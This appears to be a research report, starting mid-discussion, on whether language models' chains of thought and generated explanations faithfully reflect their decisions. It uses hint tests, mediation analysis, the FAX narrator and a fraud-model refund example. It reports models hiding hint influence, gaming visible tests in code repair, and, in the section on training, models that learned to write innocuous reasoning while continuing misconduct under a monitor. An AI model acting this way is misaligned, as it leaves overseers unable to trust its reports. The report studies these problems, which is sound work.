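Researchers disagree about whether such an omission makes the text false or only incomplete. The odd English may have led the model to write that the mismatch was serious, and that sentence may have led to the verdict. If so, the stated reason contributed to the verdict, and the text leaves out what prompted that reason. Or perhaps the model would have flagged the claim whatever it wrote, in which case the text is false if read as an account of how the model reached its verdict.

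### The hint test

Nobody can usually list the true causes of an answer, so researchers plant one:

1. A model reasons about a multiple-choice question and answers it.
2. The researchers add a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and run the model again.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its new reasoning mentions the hint as an influence. They ignore questions on which the answer doesn't switch.

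In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues arranged the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern to a wrong answer and justified it in detail without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

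Newer models trained to reason at length acknowledged the hint more often, though not reliably. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues. In a study by Chua and Evans (2025), the rate was 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this training. The difference between the two DeepSeek-R1 figures shows how much the rate depends on the choice of hints and questions. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

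The shop's engineer could run the test on a claim that the fraud model accepts, written in ordinary English but with a wrong date. If she makes the English odd and the verdict changes to fraud, but the model's reasoning mentions only the date, the reasoning fails the test. She knows the wording changed the verdict because she changed nothing else. But she can test only causes she has thought of, and reasoning that mentions the planted cause may still omit others.

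### Parallel computation and a single text

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought alone is not enough to explain a model. They call an explanation faithful if it is a correct causal abstraction of the computation, and they derive four requirements for the text:

- Each step is causally relevant, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- The conclusion depends on the written reasoning and not on some other factor.
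- The text is complete, meaning that it discloses every critical cause.
- The steps are sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law. They apply this one less strictly, because a model may reason badly and report it accurately.

They doubt that present models can meet these requirements, because a language model computes many things at once while a text presents one step after another. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the result, recognise 24 as a multiple of 8 and carry out the division in parallel. A text that describes long division covers at most one of these routes. A model can also use one route in place of another. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, the model still answered 12.

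This argument shows why texts tend to leave things out, but it doesn't show that what they include is wrong. Barez and colleagues themselves distinguish failures by how much use the text still has:

| Failure | Example | What the text is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalising a biased answer | The prompt for a trigonometry problem suggests the answer 4, and the model invents arithmetic that leads to 4 | Nothing, since it is "actively misleading" |
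| Silently correcting an error | The model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then continues with the correct value, 13 | Partly useful, because the answer is right but the written route may be wrong |
| Using a hidden shortcut | The model describes adding 36 and 59 digit by digit, but also used stored sums of similar numbers | Useful if someone checks it, because it is "lossy, not false" |

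Only the last of these failures is purely a failure of completeness. The kettle buyer's text could belong in the first row or the last, depending on whether the date mismatch had any effect.

Part of the dispute is over how to define faithfulness. Barez and colleagues make completeness a condition of it, so for them a text that omits an important cause is unfaithful by definition, though they don't require a record of every internal step. This report treats the two properties separately, so the same text can be incomplete without being unfaithful.

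They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought, and 217 of them based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's computation. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 did so. Those arguments fail if the text leaves out the deciding factor, whatever that omission is called.

### Omission and falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. They argue that a readable text has to compress a distributed computation, so it will leave out some causes. The test shows whether a model reports one known influence, but not whether the reasons in the text are real.

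They first repeated the test with three small models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B) on three sets of questions: OpenbookQA, StrategyQA and ARC-Easy. They used three types of hint:

- The professor hint attributes an answer to a Stanford professor.
- The metadata hint puts the answer in machine-readable tags.
- The black-squares hint marks the correct options in some example questions with black squares, then marks an option in the real question in the same way.

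In every combination, about 80% or more of the switched answers came with a text that did not mention the hint. For the metadata and black-squares hints, almost none of the texts mentioned it.

Zaman and Srivastava then applied two other tests to the chains of thought that had failed. In one, they replaced the chain of thought with three dots and left the hint in the prompt. If the model's answer changed, the answer had depended on the chain of thought. In the other, the unlearning test, they adjusted the model's parameters to make it less likely to produce one step of the reasoning, then had it answer without a chain of thought. A chain of thought passed if unlearning at least one of its steps changed the answer. This test only works when the original model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. The table shows their counts summed over all questions and hints.

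| Model | Failed the hint test | Of these, passed the three-dots test | Of these, passed the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4,570 of 4,910 (93%) | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 745 of 755 (99%) | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 2,503 of 2,538 (99%) | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |

A substantial share of the texts that omitted the hint therefore affected the answer, or at least contained a step that drew on knowledge the model used. But the same figures can also support the critics, since three quarters of Gemma's texts could be replaced with dots without changing the answer. The unlearning test is also lenient. A text needs only one relevant step to pass, so a long text has more chances to pass than a short one.

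Empty texts also distort the last row. Llama-3-8B produced 2,503 texts that failed the hint test, but only 273 were suitable for the three-dots test, largely because many of the others were empty or contained only end-of-text markers. An empty text can't mention a hint, so counting it as unfaithful reasoning inflates the failure rate, and leaving it out of the three-dots test raises the pass rate.

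The language model used to judge whether a text acknowledged the hint was also unreliable. People labelled 100 of the texts and found that 16 acknowledged the hint. The model identified only five of those 16 and wrongly counted nine others as acknowledging it. This doesn't overturn the main finding, since the human labels also showed that 84 of the 100 texts didn't acknowledge the hint. Zaman and Srivastava also repeated the other two tests on texts that contained no words from the hint and got similar results.

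### How much of the effect passes through the text

Causal mediation analysis separates the influence that a hint has through the text from the influence it has directly. Let x be the original prompt and c the reasoning the model wrote for it. Let x_h be the prompt with the hint and c_h the reasoning written for that one. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then on average over questions

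direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

Researchers measure the direct effect by adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the reasoning the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect effect by leaving the hint out and inserting the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it.

Suppose the fraud model gives a claim written in ordinary English a 10% probability of fraud. If the claim is reworded in odd English but the reasoning is kept from the ordinary version, the probability is 30%, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If the claim stays in ordinary English but the reasoning is taken from the odd version, the probability is 60%, so the indirect effect is 50 points. Most of the influence of the English would then pass through the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions the English.

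Using only texts that did not mention the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found that its indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. This effect was larger than the direct effect on some sets and smaller on others. With the black-squares hint, more of the influence generally passed through the text. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was usually larger. They attribute this to the hint giving away the answer, so the text serves to justify it.

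The results were less uniform for two larger models. For Llama-3.3-70B, replacing the text with dots changed the answer in only one of 659 cases with the metadata hint, so the critics' description fits that model and hint well. For Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, meaning that the written reasoning made the hinted answer less likely.

An indirect effect means that the text influences the answer, but some of the examples show that the text can still be a poor explanation. After a hint, one model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. Another skipped options it had considered without the hint, such as glaciers and grasslands. These steps helped produce the hinted answers, but a reader would take them for ordinary mistakes and would not learn that a hint had caused them.

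The kettle buyer's text would have the same fault even if the model's remark about the date led directly to the verdict. Under the tolerance set earlier for customers, a complete explanation has to include her wording, because it could have reversed the decision.

### One explanation or eight

If texts omit hints only because they are short, Zaman and Srivastava reason, then a larger allowance of text should bring the hints out. Forcing a model to write more can make it behave unnaturally, so they generated many separate texts for each question. Their measure, faithful@k, estimates the probability that at least one of k texts mentions the hint:

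faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples in which the answer switched to the hint, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 16 samples switched and two of them mention the hint, the score is 1 − 14/16 = 0.125 for a single text and 1 − 3,003/12,870 = 0.767 for eight texts.

With 128 samples per question and the professor hint, Gemma's score reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. For the other two hints, more samples barely raised any small model's score. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that models treat a person's recommendation, but not a tag or a black square, as worth acknowledging.

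A customer receives only one explanation, though. In the worked example, 14 of the 16 texts omit the hint, so she has an 87.5% chance of getting one that omits it, regardless of the score at k = 8. Even if she received eight texts, she couldn't pick out the best one without already knowing the missing cause.

A rising score is also weak evidence that the omissions are due to compression, because chance would produce a rise too. If every text had an independent one-in-eight probability of mentioning the hint, faithful@k would rise from 0.125 at k = 1 to 0.66 at k = 8. If the probability were one in a thousand, the score would still be under 0.02 at k = 16 and the curve would look flat. Chance can therefore produce both the steady rise and the different curves for different hints, which Zaman and Srivastava cite against the objection that faithful@k picks out lucky runs.

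The judge's errors add up in the same way. It wrongly credited nine of the 84 texts that did not acknowledge the hint, or about 11%. At that rate, 16 texts that all omit the hint would score about 0.85. The flat curves for the other hints show that the judge didn't make this many errors everywhere, but its errors could account for some of Gemma's rise.

Zaman and Srivastava propose that more samples would expose an incomplete account but would not change an unfaithful one. Because the curves are flat, most of the small models' omissions of the metadata and black-squares hints are unfaithful by the defence's own standard.

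Repeated sampling can still help an engineer. She could have the fraud model reason about the same claim 50 times, list every factor that any of the texts mentions, and rerun the claim with each factor changed in turn. If even one text mentioned the customer's English, she would know to test whether it affects the model's decision.

### Information that bypasses the text

The hint test needs a planted cause. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for a measure that works for any prompt P, chain of thought C and answer A. They require three properties:

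- Sufficiency means that the text settles the answer, so the uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness means that the prompt reveals almost nothing more about the answer once the text is known, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity means that changing the text changes the answer.

Suppose the fraud model writes only "the delivery date does not match" for every claim with a wrong date, then flags the half of those claims that are in odd English. Someone who has read only the text still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the verdict, which reading the claim would remove. I(P; A | C) is therefore 1 bit. This shows that something in the claim affected the verdict without going through the text, even if nobody has suspected the English.

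An explanation can be complete in this sense and still omit something that mattered. Suppose the model instead writes "the mismatch is serious" when the English is odd and "the mismatch is minor" when it is ordinary, and the verdict always follows from that phrase. The text then determines the verdict, so I(P; A | C) is zero, although the text never mentions the English. A text that copied the entire claim could also score zero without showing which part affected the verdict. The measure detects only influence that bypasses the text, so it misses influence that passes through the text without being named, as much of it did in the mediation analysis.

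Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a large model, so Jia and colleagues use substitutes. One compares the model's usual answers with those it gives when blocked from looking back at the prompt while writing the answer. Another uses gradients to measure how sensitive the answer is to each word, then calculates the prompt's and the reasoning's shares of that sensitivity.

They checked the substitute measures on two models with known differences. On science questions where a hint had changed the answer, four language-model judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so 54.3% of the time. The gradient measures ranked the two models in the same order as the judges, as did a measure of how well a separate model could infer the answer from the text. The blocking-based measure of necessity reversed the order,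 and the blocking-based measure of completeness became erratic when a model was nearly certain of its answer.

Ranking two models correctly is weak evidence that the measure works, since a random guess would be right half the time. Gradients can also miss an input that matters, so a low share for the prompt doesn't prove that all the influence comes from the text.

Another approach examines which factors the model's written reasoning includes. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) distinguish faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well an observer can oversee a model by reading its reasoning. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that a model can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits key factors, and that monitorability differs sharply between model families.

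Someone who monitors an agent for misconduct may not need a full account of its reasoning, because text that reveals any part of a harmful plan is useful even if it leaves out most of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept this use, and they also accept that a model is more likely to depend on its written steps when a task is too hard to solve without them. A customer whose claim was refused can rely less on the model's explanation, because a model can judge a short claim form without writing out any steps.

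### Training a system to depend on its own report

Instead of testing a report, researchers can build a system whose behaviour depends on it. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) tried this in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, with an agent that moves through a simulated building of five rooms. Four of the rooms each contain a duck with a made-up tag such as "dax" or "plork", and the agent has to collect the duck with a given tag. The tags occasionally change places, so the agent has to remember where each one is and update its memory.

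A small added network, called a decoder, reads the agent's memory and reports which room the agent believes each tag is in. Roy and colleagues call the report correlationally faithful if the agent's behaviour matches it, and causally faithful if changing the report changes the behaviour to match. An ordinary decoder's report can be only correlationally faithful, because nothing in the agent depends on it.

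Feeding the report back into the agent made almost no difference, because the agent already had the same information in memory and could ignore the report. The researchers therefore sometimes reset the agent's memory during training to its state at the start of the episode, leaving the agent only its latest report. To keep finding ducks, it had to learn to write useful reports and act on them.

To test the result, they inserted reports that placed the wanted duck in a random room and recorded whether the agent went there. When the reports used a fixed format that covered all four tags, all three versions of the training made the agent follow the inserted report far more often. With simple sentences about one tag, the reward-based version still worked well, another had a moderate effect, and the third had little or none.

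The method makes a report complete by giving the agent nothing else to rely on. This works when only four locations matter, but Roy and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for more complex tasks, where no short report could hold everything relevant. They also had to supply the correct locations during training. To do the same for a fraud model, someone would first need to know which factors its reports should contain.

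### Training language models in the same way

A language model's training data partly determines how much it depends on its written steps. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) studied this in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, using very small models that solve arithmetic problems such as 2 × 9 − 19 by first writing 18 − 19. They trained the models on examples in which a set share of the written steps contained a random error, then changed the models' written step to see whether the answer changed accordingly. Below a critical error rate, the models calculated the answer from the written step. Above it, they increasingly calculated the answer directly from the original problem, and the step became irrelevant.

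Jia and colleagues change the training method instead. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a correct answer regardless of how the model reached it, so a shortcut from prompt to answer gets the same reward as open reasoning. They leave the rewards alone and restrict what the model learns from them. Their most consistent method lets only the positions in the reasoning text directly shape the changes to the model's parameters. They tried it on three tasks:

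- In arithmetic with a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time, ordinary training taught a model to follow the guess and seldom mention it. The new method made mentions much more common and improved accuracy when the guess was wrong.
- In a code-repair task, models could earn the reward by storing the answers to the visible tests instead of fixing the program. Ordinary training almost never led them to write about this, while the new method often did.
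- In mathematics, a model trained without any hints later received wrong ones. It followed them about as often under either method. Under ordinary training its reasoning mentioned them less and less, while under the new one implicit mentions reached about 90%.

In the code-repair task, the method did not stop the cheating. The models passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, though someone who read the reasoning could now see why.

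The arithmetic figures may overstate how often the models mentioned the guess, because the researchers counted any text containing the guessed number, and a model that solved the problem unaided would often write the same number. They therefore also changed the guess, either in the prompt or in the reasoning. With ordinary training, the answer depended more and more on the guess in the prompt. With the new method, the guess in the reasoning had roughly as much influence as the one in the prompt, or more. All the models were small, with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

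*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies explanations that a model writes after its answer. The researchers score how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compare the two rankings. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of everyday questions, with contributions estimated by LIME, the average rank correlation was 0.18. When the model wrote five explanations for each answer, the best averaged 0.32 and the worst 0.05. The researchers then trained models to prefer the better explanations.

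The training improved the match, and the improvement carried over to other subjects but not to other attribution methods. An explanation that matched the answer better by one method's scores was not reliably better by another's, so the models may have learned to score well on one particular method. Even a perfect match would leave room for error, because an explanation can draw on the right words and misstate their effect. For example, an explanation stating that the customer's English played no part would itself depend on her English.

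Other training methods reward what the text states. Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that helps a second model predict behaviour on changed inputs, so simulatability becomes a training goal instead of a test. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) train models to write openly about exploiting flaws in a reward, but Zaman and Srivastava point out that the tests closely resembled the training examples, so it is unclear how far this behaviour extends beyond similar cases.

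Rewarding or penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) in which training penalised models when a monitor found misconduct in their reasoning. The models learned to write harmless-looking text and continued the misconduct. Similarly, if a shop penalised its fraud-detection model for commenting on customers' English, the model could learn to stop mentioning the English while still using it to judge fraud.

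## Language models that write the explanation for the user

The kettle buyer is unlikely to read an attribution graph or a table of SHAP scores. If the shop wants to base her letter on more than the log entry, it can use a narrator, a language model that turns the results of explanation tools into prose. The narrator usually chooses the tools as well. When the buyer asks why the shop refused her claim, the narrator might calculate SHAP scores for the parts of the claim, look up statistics on past claims and read a verbalizer's descriptions of the fraud model's activations before it writes to her.

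### How a narrator can mislead

| What the narrator has to work with | What it writes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP gives the kettle's price a high score, although changing the price never changes the verdict | "The value of your order counted against you." | Repeating a wrong tool output |
| No tool reports anything about the customer's account | "Your account is new, which raises the risk of fraud." | Adding a cause from general knowledge |
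| The shop refuses claims without a photograph twice as often as claims with one | "We refused your claim because you did not attach a photograph." | Turning a correlation into a "because" |
| One activation description out of 40 mentions a possible repeat claimant | "Our system recognised you as a repeat claimant." | Dropping uncertainty |

Each of these sentences sounds reasonable, and the customer can't check them because she never sees the tools' results. Even if everything the narrator writes is true, it can still leave out the effect of her English if it never runs a tool that would reveal it.

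### Testing a draft claim by claim

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a narrator called FAX that tests its own draft against the model it is explaining. It works in six steps:

1. The language model chooses tools, runs them and drafts an answer.
2. It splits the draft into separate claims, each specific enough to test.
3. It notes where the support for each claim came from, which may be a rerun of the target model, a less reliable tool such as SHAP, or its own general knowledge.
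4. For each claim that no rerun supports, it plans up to three tests. The best tests are those that would come out differently if the claim were false.
5. It runs the tests and marks each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
6. It writes the final answer, keeping corroborated claims and removing or rewriting refuted ones. It omits inconclusive claims or states them with a warning.

The tests can use only two tools. State editing changes the input and reruns the target model. Counterfactual search looks for a small change to the input that alters the decision, and accepts the change only after a rerun confirms it. Kim and colleagues call these tools "inherently faithful" because their results show what the model actually did. SHAP can suggest claims, but they have to be confirmed with one of these two tools.

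At the refund shop, FAX could change the price of the kettle, the age of the account and the missing photograph in turn. The fraud model would still flag the claim each time, so FAX would mark all three sentences as refuted. If the input contained nothing about earlier claims, FAX would have nothing to edit to test the sentence about a repeat claimant. It would mark that sentence as inconclusive, and the letter would omit it or present it as a guess.

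### The Crafter benchmark

Kim and colleagues evaluated FAX in Crafter, a simple game similar to Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. They trained three policies, which are learned rules for choosing actions. One earned extra rewards for progress towards diamonds, another earned them for collecting many items, and the third was penalized for attacking monsters. Two policies can choose the same action in the same situation for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain either of them.

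The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a game situation and a question. Ten questions ask why the policy did something, 11 ask what it would do if something changed, ten ask when it would take a certain action, and ten ask about its plans.

To score an explanation, another language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each prediction gives a change to the game situation and the action the policy should take if the explanation is right. A program makes the change and runs the policy, and the faithfulness score is the share of correct predictions. Language models also rate how informative and fluent each explanation is.

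| Method | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard of raw tool outputs | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Plain narrator without tools | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Narrator that uses tools as it likes | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| FAX without checking | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FAX with checking | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

The plain narrator had the rules of the game, the current situation and the policy's choice, but no way to examine the policy further. Tools alone barely helped, since narrators that used them without checking their drafts scored only 0.17 and 0.18.

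The plain narrator still scored 0.85 for informativeness. Under the rating instructions, this meant how confident a user would feel about predicting the policy's behaviour, regardless of whether the explanation was correct, so the score measures something close to plausibility.

### What a score of 0.46 means

FAX's score means that 46% of the predictions based on its explanations came true. The share of its statements that were true may differ, because the evaluating model can draw a wrong prediction from a true statement or propose an edit that makes no sense in the game. The score also doesn't measure how much of what mattered the explanations covered. Kim and colleagues compare it to precision, since every test comes from something the explanation implies. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may therefore get easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy.

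The score also depends on the evaluator. With a smaller language model as the judge, FAX scored 0.28 and still came first, ahead of the dashboard at 0.17. When the original judge scored the same FAX explanations again, with new predictions, the result was 0.40. The score is therefore more useful for comparing methods than as an absolute measure.

Part of FAX's lead may come from the reruns themselves. Its explanations can include the edits it tried and what the policy did, which the evaluator could use directly to make correct predictions. In a separate experiment on tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave predictions that copied an edit from the explanation only 0.3 of the usual weight, but they describe no such discount for Crafter. They also acknowledge that they did not compare FAX with a narrator that made as many reruns without aiming them at particular claims.

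FAX also processed more tokens with the check, about 38,700 per question compared with 14,900 without it. Kim and colleagues did not test whether people who read the checked explanations understood the policies any better.

### Why reflection did not help

An approach that takes less computation is to have the narrator reread and correct its own draft. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of reflection on the same drafts that FAX had checked. The language model identified which parts to keep, revise or remove, without running any tools, then wrote a final answer. When the versions were scored together, the unrevised drafts and the reflection versions both scored 0.18, while FAX scored 0.40. FAX did better than reflection in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

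The data-processing inequality suggests why reflection can't add information about the policy. During reflection, the narrator has only its draft and the tool outputs and general knowledge it had when it wrote that draft. Rereading may reveal a contradiction between the draft and a tool output, but the sentence about the missing photograph would sound just as reasonable the second time.

### Misleading scores on familiar data

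Kim and colleagues also tested the narrators on three well-known datasets on diabetes, repeat offending and credit risk. The evaluator only had to predict whether an edit would raise or lower a model's estimated probability, so guessing would score about 0.5. The plain narrator scored highest, at 0.74, although it had no tools or dataset description. FAX scored 0.70, and TalkToModel, an older system that answers questions about models by running explanation tools, scored 0.65.

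A language model has already learned that high blood glucose is a sign of diabetes, and a classifier trained on medical data has probably learned the same. The plain narrator could therefore predict the classifier's behaviour without any information about that classifier.

To test this, Kim and colleagues removed the most important input, such as glucose, from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. FAX's average barely changed, at 0.71. The plain narrator's average fell to 0.60 in the paper's tables, or 0.68 in its text, but the narrator's score on diabetes rose from 0.71 to 0.79. The researchers treat the experiment as a diagnostic because the effect was uneven and because retraining can change a classifier in other ways.

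The shop could make the same mistake when it evaluates a narrator. Most people would guess that a fraud model treats wrong dates as a sign of fraud, so a letter about dates could score well even if the narrator had never run the model. Odd English would be a better test, because fewer people would expect it to matter.

### What checking leaves out

FAX would approve the incomplete letter that the kettle buyer has already received. According to the draft, the date mismatch led to the refusal. When FAX corrects the date, the fraud model passes her claim, so FAX marks the sentence as corroborated. FAX doesn't require a test of whether the buyer's English affected the decision, because the draft doesn't mention it.

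Counterfactual search might find the missing cause, but it could also stop at the date, since correcting the date is enough to change the verdict. It also can only change inputs that somebody has defined. In Crafter, state editing works on 104 named features of the game. A refund claim has no such list, so the shop would have to suspect that the English mattered before the search could test it.

Checking can remove true causes. Suppose the fraud model flagged any claim with a wrong date or odd English, and the draft correctly named both. Correcting only one fault would leave the claim flagged, so if FAX tested the two reasons separately, it could mark both as refuted, and the letter would lose the only reasons for the refusal. FAX has enough tests to try both corrections together, but its instructions are to isolate variables where possible, which favours changing one thing at a time.

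A corroborated claim may also hold only for the case FAX tested. Kim and colleagues warn that "verified" does not guarantee global correctness and that FAX can miss relevant factors. To make the letter more complete, the shop would need to search for causes separately before the narrator starts writing, for example by rewriting each phrase of the claim in turn and rerunning the model.

### Letting a language model choose the evidence

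A narrator can also skip the tools and pick out the passages of a text that seem most important. *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) compared such choices with SHAP on transcripts of elementary mathematics lessons. Seventeen models rated the quality of the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. Eight were smaller language models trained on experts' ratings, and SHAP ranked the sentences that contributed most to their scores. The other nine were general-purpose language models, which each listed ten sentences as the most influential. These lists are not prose explanations, but a narrator would have to make similar choices before writing one.

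The two methods chose largely different sentences. On average, a language model's list shared only one or two of its ten sentences with SHAP's.

Bueno and colleagues then deleted the chosen sentences one by one and had the models rate the lesson again. For BERT large, the trained model that reacted most, deleting SHAP's ten sentences lowered the rating by about 0.33 points in total, compared with 0.08 for random sentences. Deleting the sentences chosen by general-purpose models had less effect on the trained models tested. However, the sentence that SHAP ranked first for a trained model often had a large effect on a general-purpose model's rating as well. The researchers conclude that SHAP's explanations are more faithful and transfer better between models.

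The results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Qwen3 235B, a general-purpose model, had the largest shift, about 0.39 points, when the researchers deleted the sentences it had listed. The averages also include both increases and decreases, which can cancel out, so a list of influential sentences could still score near zero. The best of the trained models was wrong by 0.96 points on average, no better than giving every lesson the median rating. SHAP may have described that model accurately, but the model had learned little about what distinguishes good feedback from bad.

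The small overlap should still concern the shop, because a narrator that reads the kettle buyer's claim and picks out whatever looks suspicious may choose passages that had little effect on the fraud model.

### Summaries of how an agent behaves

A manager at the shop might want to know which claims the fraud model tends to refuse, rather than why it refused one claim. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used a language model to write this kind of general summary about agents that had learned by trial and error to move through small grid worlds containing keys, doors, lava or moving obstacles. A program recorded 50 runs of each agent and described every step in words, and GPT-4 Turbo summarised the patterns.

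Six graduate students who worked on such agents watched videos about two minutes long and wrote their own summaries. On average, the generated summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students agreed with 82% of the generated summaries' points, with half credit for partial matches. One generated summary included the claim that an agent frequently checks for walls around it, and every student who assessed that claim rejected it.

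These figures measure agreement with people who had watched the agent, and those people couldn't see its computation either. The summaries are also limited by what the program puts into words. If the shop's program described each claim only by its date, price and product, the language model would have no evidence that the customer's English mattered.

In a separate study, 192 people saw a text summary of an agent and a video of important moments from its runs, and 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, gives the same figure. The participants then had to match summaries to the right agents. Those who used text were not significantly more accurate than those who used video on any of the three questions, though they were significantly more confident on one.

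Some participants also thought the text explained more than it could. One wrote that it explained why the agent made odd turns, but GPT-4 Turbo had seen only a record of the agent's surroundings, actions and rewards, so it had inferred the reasons from behaviour. Admoni (2026) acknowledges in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* that as summaries become more abstract and fluent, it gets harder to tell whether they reflect what the agent does.

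### What readers do with simplified explanations

A language model that has to keep an explanation short can simplify the reasons, which makes the explanation less sound, or leave some out, which makes it less complete. The song-recommendation study by Kulesza and colleagues compared how these choices affected people's ideas of how the system works. Completeness seemed to matter more than soundness. Participants who received the most complete explanations named an average of 5.5 song features that the system really used and 4.6 that it didn't. For the other participants, the averages were 4.3 and 6.3.

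Very accurate explanations had drawbacks. Participants who saw the real decision trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail roughly twice as often as the other participants. They also spent less time on the overview of the whole process, perhaps because the trees took up their attention.

Oversimplified explanations caused a different problem by reducing trust. The three participants with the lowest trust scores had explanations that covered the whole process but reduced the 100 trees to a single question. One of them could not understand why the system kept mentioning only loudness. These participants rightly doubted that their explanations were accurate, but they also wrongly doubted that they were complete.

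Kulesza and colleagues suggest that if people find a full explanation too much effort, designers should reduce soundness before completeness. That may be sensible for song recommendations, where misunderstanding the system does little harm. But a false reason in a refund letter could lead the customer to correct something that has no effect on the verdict.

The study also suggests that a narrator may need to do more than state its uncertainty. Three of the four groups could see how confident the system was in each recommendation, but only two people mentioned it, once each. The study was small, so all these differences are tentative.

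Fluent writing could make omissions harder to notice. *New theory on explanatory completeness* describes five studies in support of the single-mental-picture theory mentioned earlier. A language model that turns scattered evidence into one coherent story gives readers such a picture.

### Explanations that need not reveal the mechanism

Some researchers argue that an explanation can be useful to its reader without describing how the system reached its decision. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues proposed in *Rationalization* (2018) that AI systems should explain their actions the way a person would. They point out that people often lack full access to the reasons for their own behaviour and make up plausible ones when asked, and that listeners still accept these rationalizations and gain some insight from them. A machine's rationalizations could be easy to understand, build rapport and arrive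 quickly enough for people working alongside a robot.

They tested this with Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. Twelve people played it while thinking aloud, and the researchers used their comments to write rules for generating similar sentences. A neural network then learned to produce a sentence from the state of the game and the agent's move. Its sentences matched the right rule 69% to 80% of the time, depending on the map. This score measures whether a sentence suits the situation, not whether it describes the agent's reasons.

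Fifty-three people watched three robots that behaved identically. One robot gave rationalizations, another only announced its moves, and the third displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the first. Some felt they understood what it was thinking, and one person wrote that it "felt like a friend".

The study supports the claim that people like rationalizations, but it can't show that they would prefer one to a faithful explanation, because it did not include a robot that gave its true reasons in plain language. The comparison with human conversation is also doubtful. People can often guess each other's motives because they think in similar ways, but Ehsan and colleagues themselves note that learning algorithms do not learn to play Frogger as people do. The sentences described how human players thought about the game, and the agent may have worked quite differently.

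Ehsan and colleagues also want explanations to help an operator retrain a robot or report a bug when the robot fails. The operator needs to know the real cause of the failure to do this. Ehsan and colleagues accept that rationalizations may then need support from more accurate methods. Admoni warns that persuasive explanations can give people a false sense of understanding. An operator misled in this way would have no reason to look for more accurate methods.

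Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, defends usefulness on different grounds, drawing on a theory of how people in organisations make sense of events to argue that an account is valuable partly because it can guide effective action. Li's system therefore keeps a set of explanations and revises them based on how well they help predict outcomes. This test is stricter than asking whether people like an explanation. But Li uses "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches the real relationships in the data, so a faithful explanation could correctly describe which customers commit fraud and still misstate why the shop's model refused the kettle buyer.

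How accurate an explanation must be depends on what the reader wants to do with it. Someone working next to a robot may only need to know that it is waiting for a car to pass, and she can soon check this by seeing whether it moves once the car has gone. The kettle buyer wants to challenge a decision and has no similar way to check the explanation she was given. Ehsan and colleagues planned to study how inaccurate rationalizations can become before people lose confidence in them. If people tolerate a lot of inaccuracy, customers like her could go on trusting letters that give the wrong reason.
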